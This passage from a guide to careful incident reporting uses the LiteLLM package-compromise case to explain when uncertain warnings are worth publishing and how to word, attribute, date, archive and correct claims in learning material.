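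A rough calculation shows when an uncertain warning is worth publishing. Suppose the report is true with probability *p*. If it is true, acting on the warning saves readers *L*, net of the cost of acting. If it is false, they waste that cost, *C*. The warning does more good than harm on average when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 20 times *C*, a probability of about 5% is enough.

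That supports advice that is easy to follow, such as "don't install version 1.107.0 today", but not early statements about who did it or how many people lost data. Readers can't act on those statements, which can do lasting harm if they are wrong. Too many false alarms also raise *C*, because people stop reading the warnings.

A drawback of this policy is that early errors persist, as the log-file explanation for LiteLLM did. Labels such as "unconfirmed" are an incomplete safeguard because people often leave them out when they copy a sentence. It is safer to put the uncertainty in the sentence itself, as in "Socket says that it found malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0", and to state when the warning will be reviewed.

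### Wording for learning material

Even a well-graded case can go wrong in the writing. These sentences use the LiteLLM case to show five common problems:

| Problem | Weak | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "Could have" and "did" | The malware stole the keys of everyone who ran LiteLLM 1.107.0. | The malware could steal keys from any system that ran LiteLLM 1.107.0. Wiz reports that the attacker tested some stolen AWS credentials. |
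| Who says so | The attacker got in with a key that nobody had revoked. | LiteLLM says that the attacker got in with a key it had failed to revoke. |
| Dates | LiteLLM doesn't yet know how the attacker got in. | On 21 October 2026 LiteLLM had not confirmed how the attacker got in. It published its explanation on 23 October. |
| Archived links | LiteLLM's notice says that the attack began at 4:00 AM. | LiteLLM's notice, as Help Net Security quoted it on 22 October 2026, put the attack at "4:00 AM PST". |
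| Visible corrections | The attacker got in with a leaked key. (Updated) | Correction, 24 October 2026: this page said that the attacker took the tokens from log files. LiteLLM now says that a leaked key gave access to them. |

The first rule also applies to understatement. "Could have" is wrong if there is good evidence that something happened, and an author who adds it everywhere will understate real attacks. In the March case, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) has "exposed" in the headline but "may have exposed" in the summary. According to Help Net Security, the firm Hudson Rock had examined an archive stolen in that attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A writer can therefore state that Hudson Rock made this link, which is more informative than either verb. But a domain in the archive doesn't prove that the organisation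 lost a working password.

A claim needs attribution only where readers would otherwise misjudge its support. In a paragraph plainly based on LiteLLM's account, naming the company once is enough. Established claims can often go without attribution, because attributing the existence of the malicious release to LiteLLM could suggest that it is only the company's opinion.

Dates matter most in sentences with words such as "yet", "recently" and "so far", because those sentences can become false without anyone editing the page. Times need a time zone, preferably UTC. LiteLLM's "4:00 AM PST", read literally, is 12:00 UTC, 21 minutes after the malicious package appeared. California was on daylight time in October, so the company may have meant 11:00 UTC, but that is 39 minutes before the package appeared. Jensen and Wang later gave about 4:40 AM PDT, which matches the upload.

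General statements also depend on their date and context. The October notice says that "all previous versions are safe", presumably meaning that they don't contain this malware. This would be dangerous as general advice, because versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained different malware, and LiteLLM's notices list flaws in other old versions.

A live page may change and stop supporting the sentence that cites it. The opening of LiteLLM's notice used to give the time "4:00 AM PST" but now says "in the early morning", and none of the dated notes at the top mentions the change. Registry pages change even faster. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a Python forum thread about the March attack, a user looked for the reported version 1.82.8, found only 1.82.6 and asked whether PyPI had rolled back the change. An author should save a copy of each important page in a public web archive on the day of reading,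 and cite both the copy and its date. For malicious software, a hash and a trusted analysis are better than a link to the file.

LiteLLM made its main correction openly. It left the mistaken explanation in the notice as a record of the investigation and added a dated note linking to the new account. That works for an incident log, where readers may want to know what the company believed at each stage. It works less well for teaching, because an earlier update still points readers to the old explanation further down the page. In learning material, the author should correct the sentence itself and put a short note beside it with the date, the old claim and the reason for the change. If the error also appeared in slides, a quiz or a translation, the note should list those too, because students may never return to the original page.
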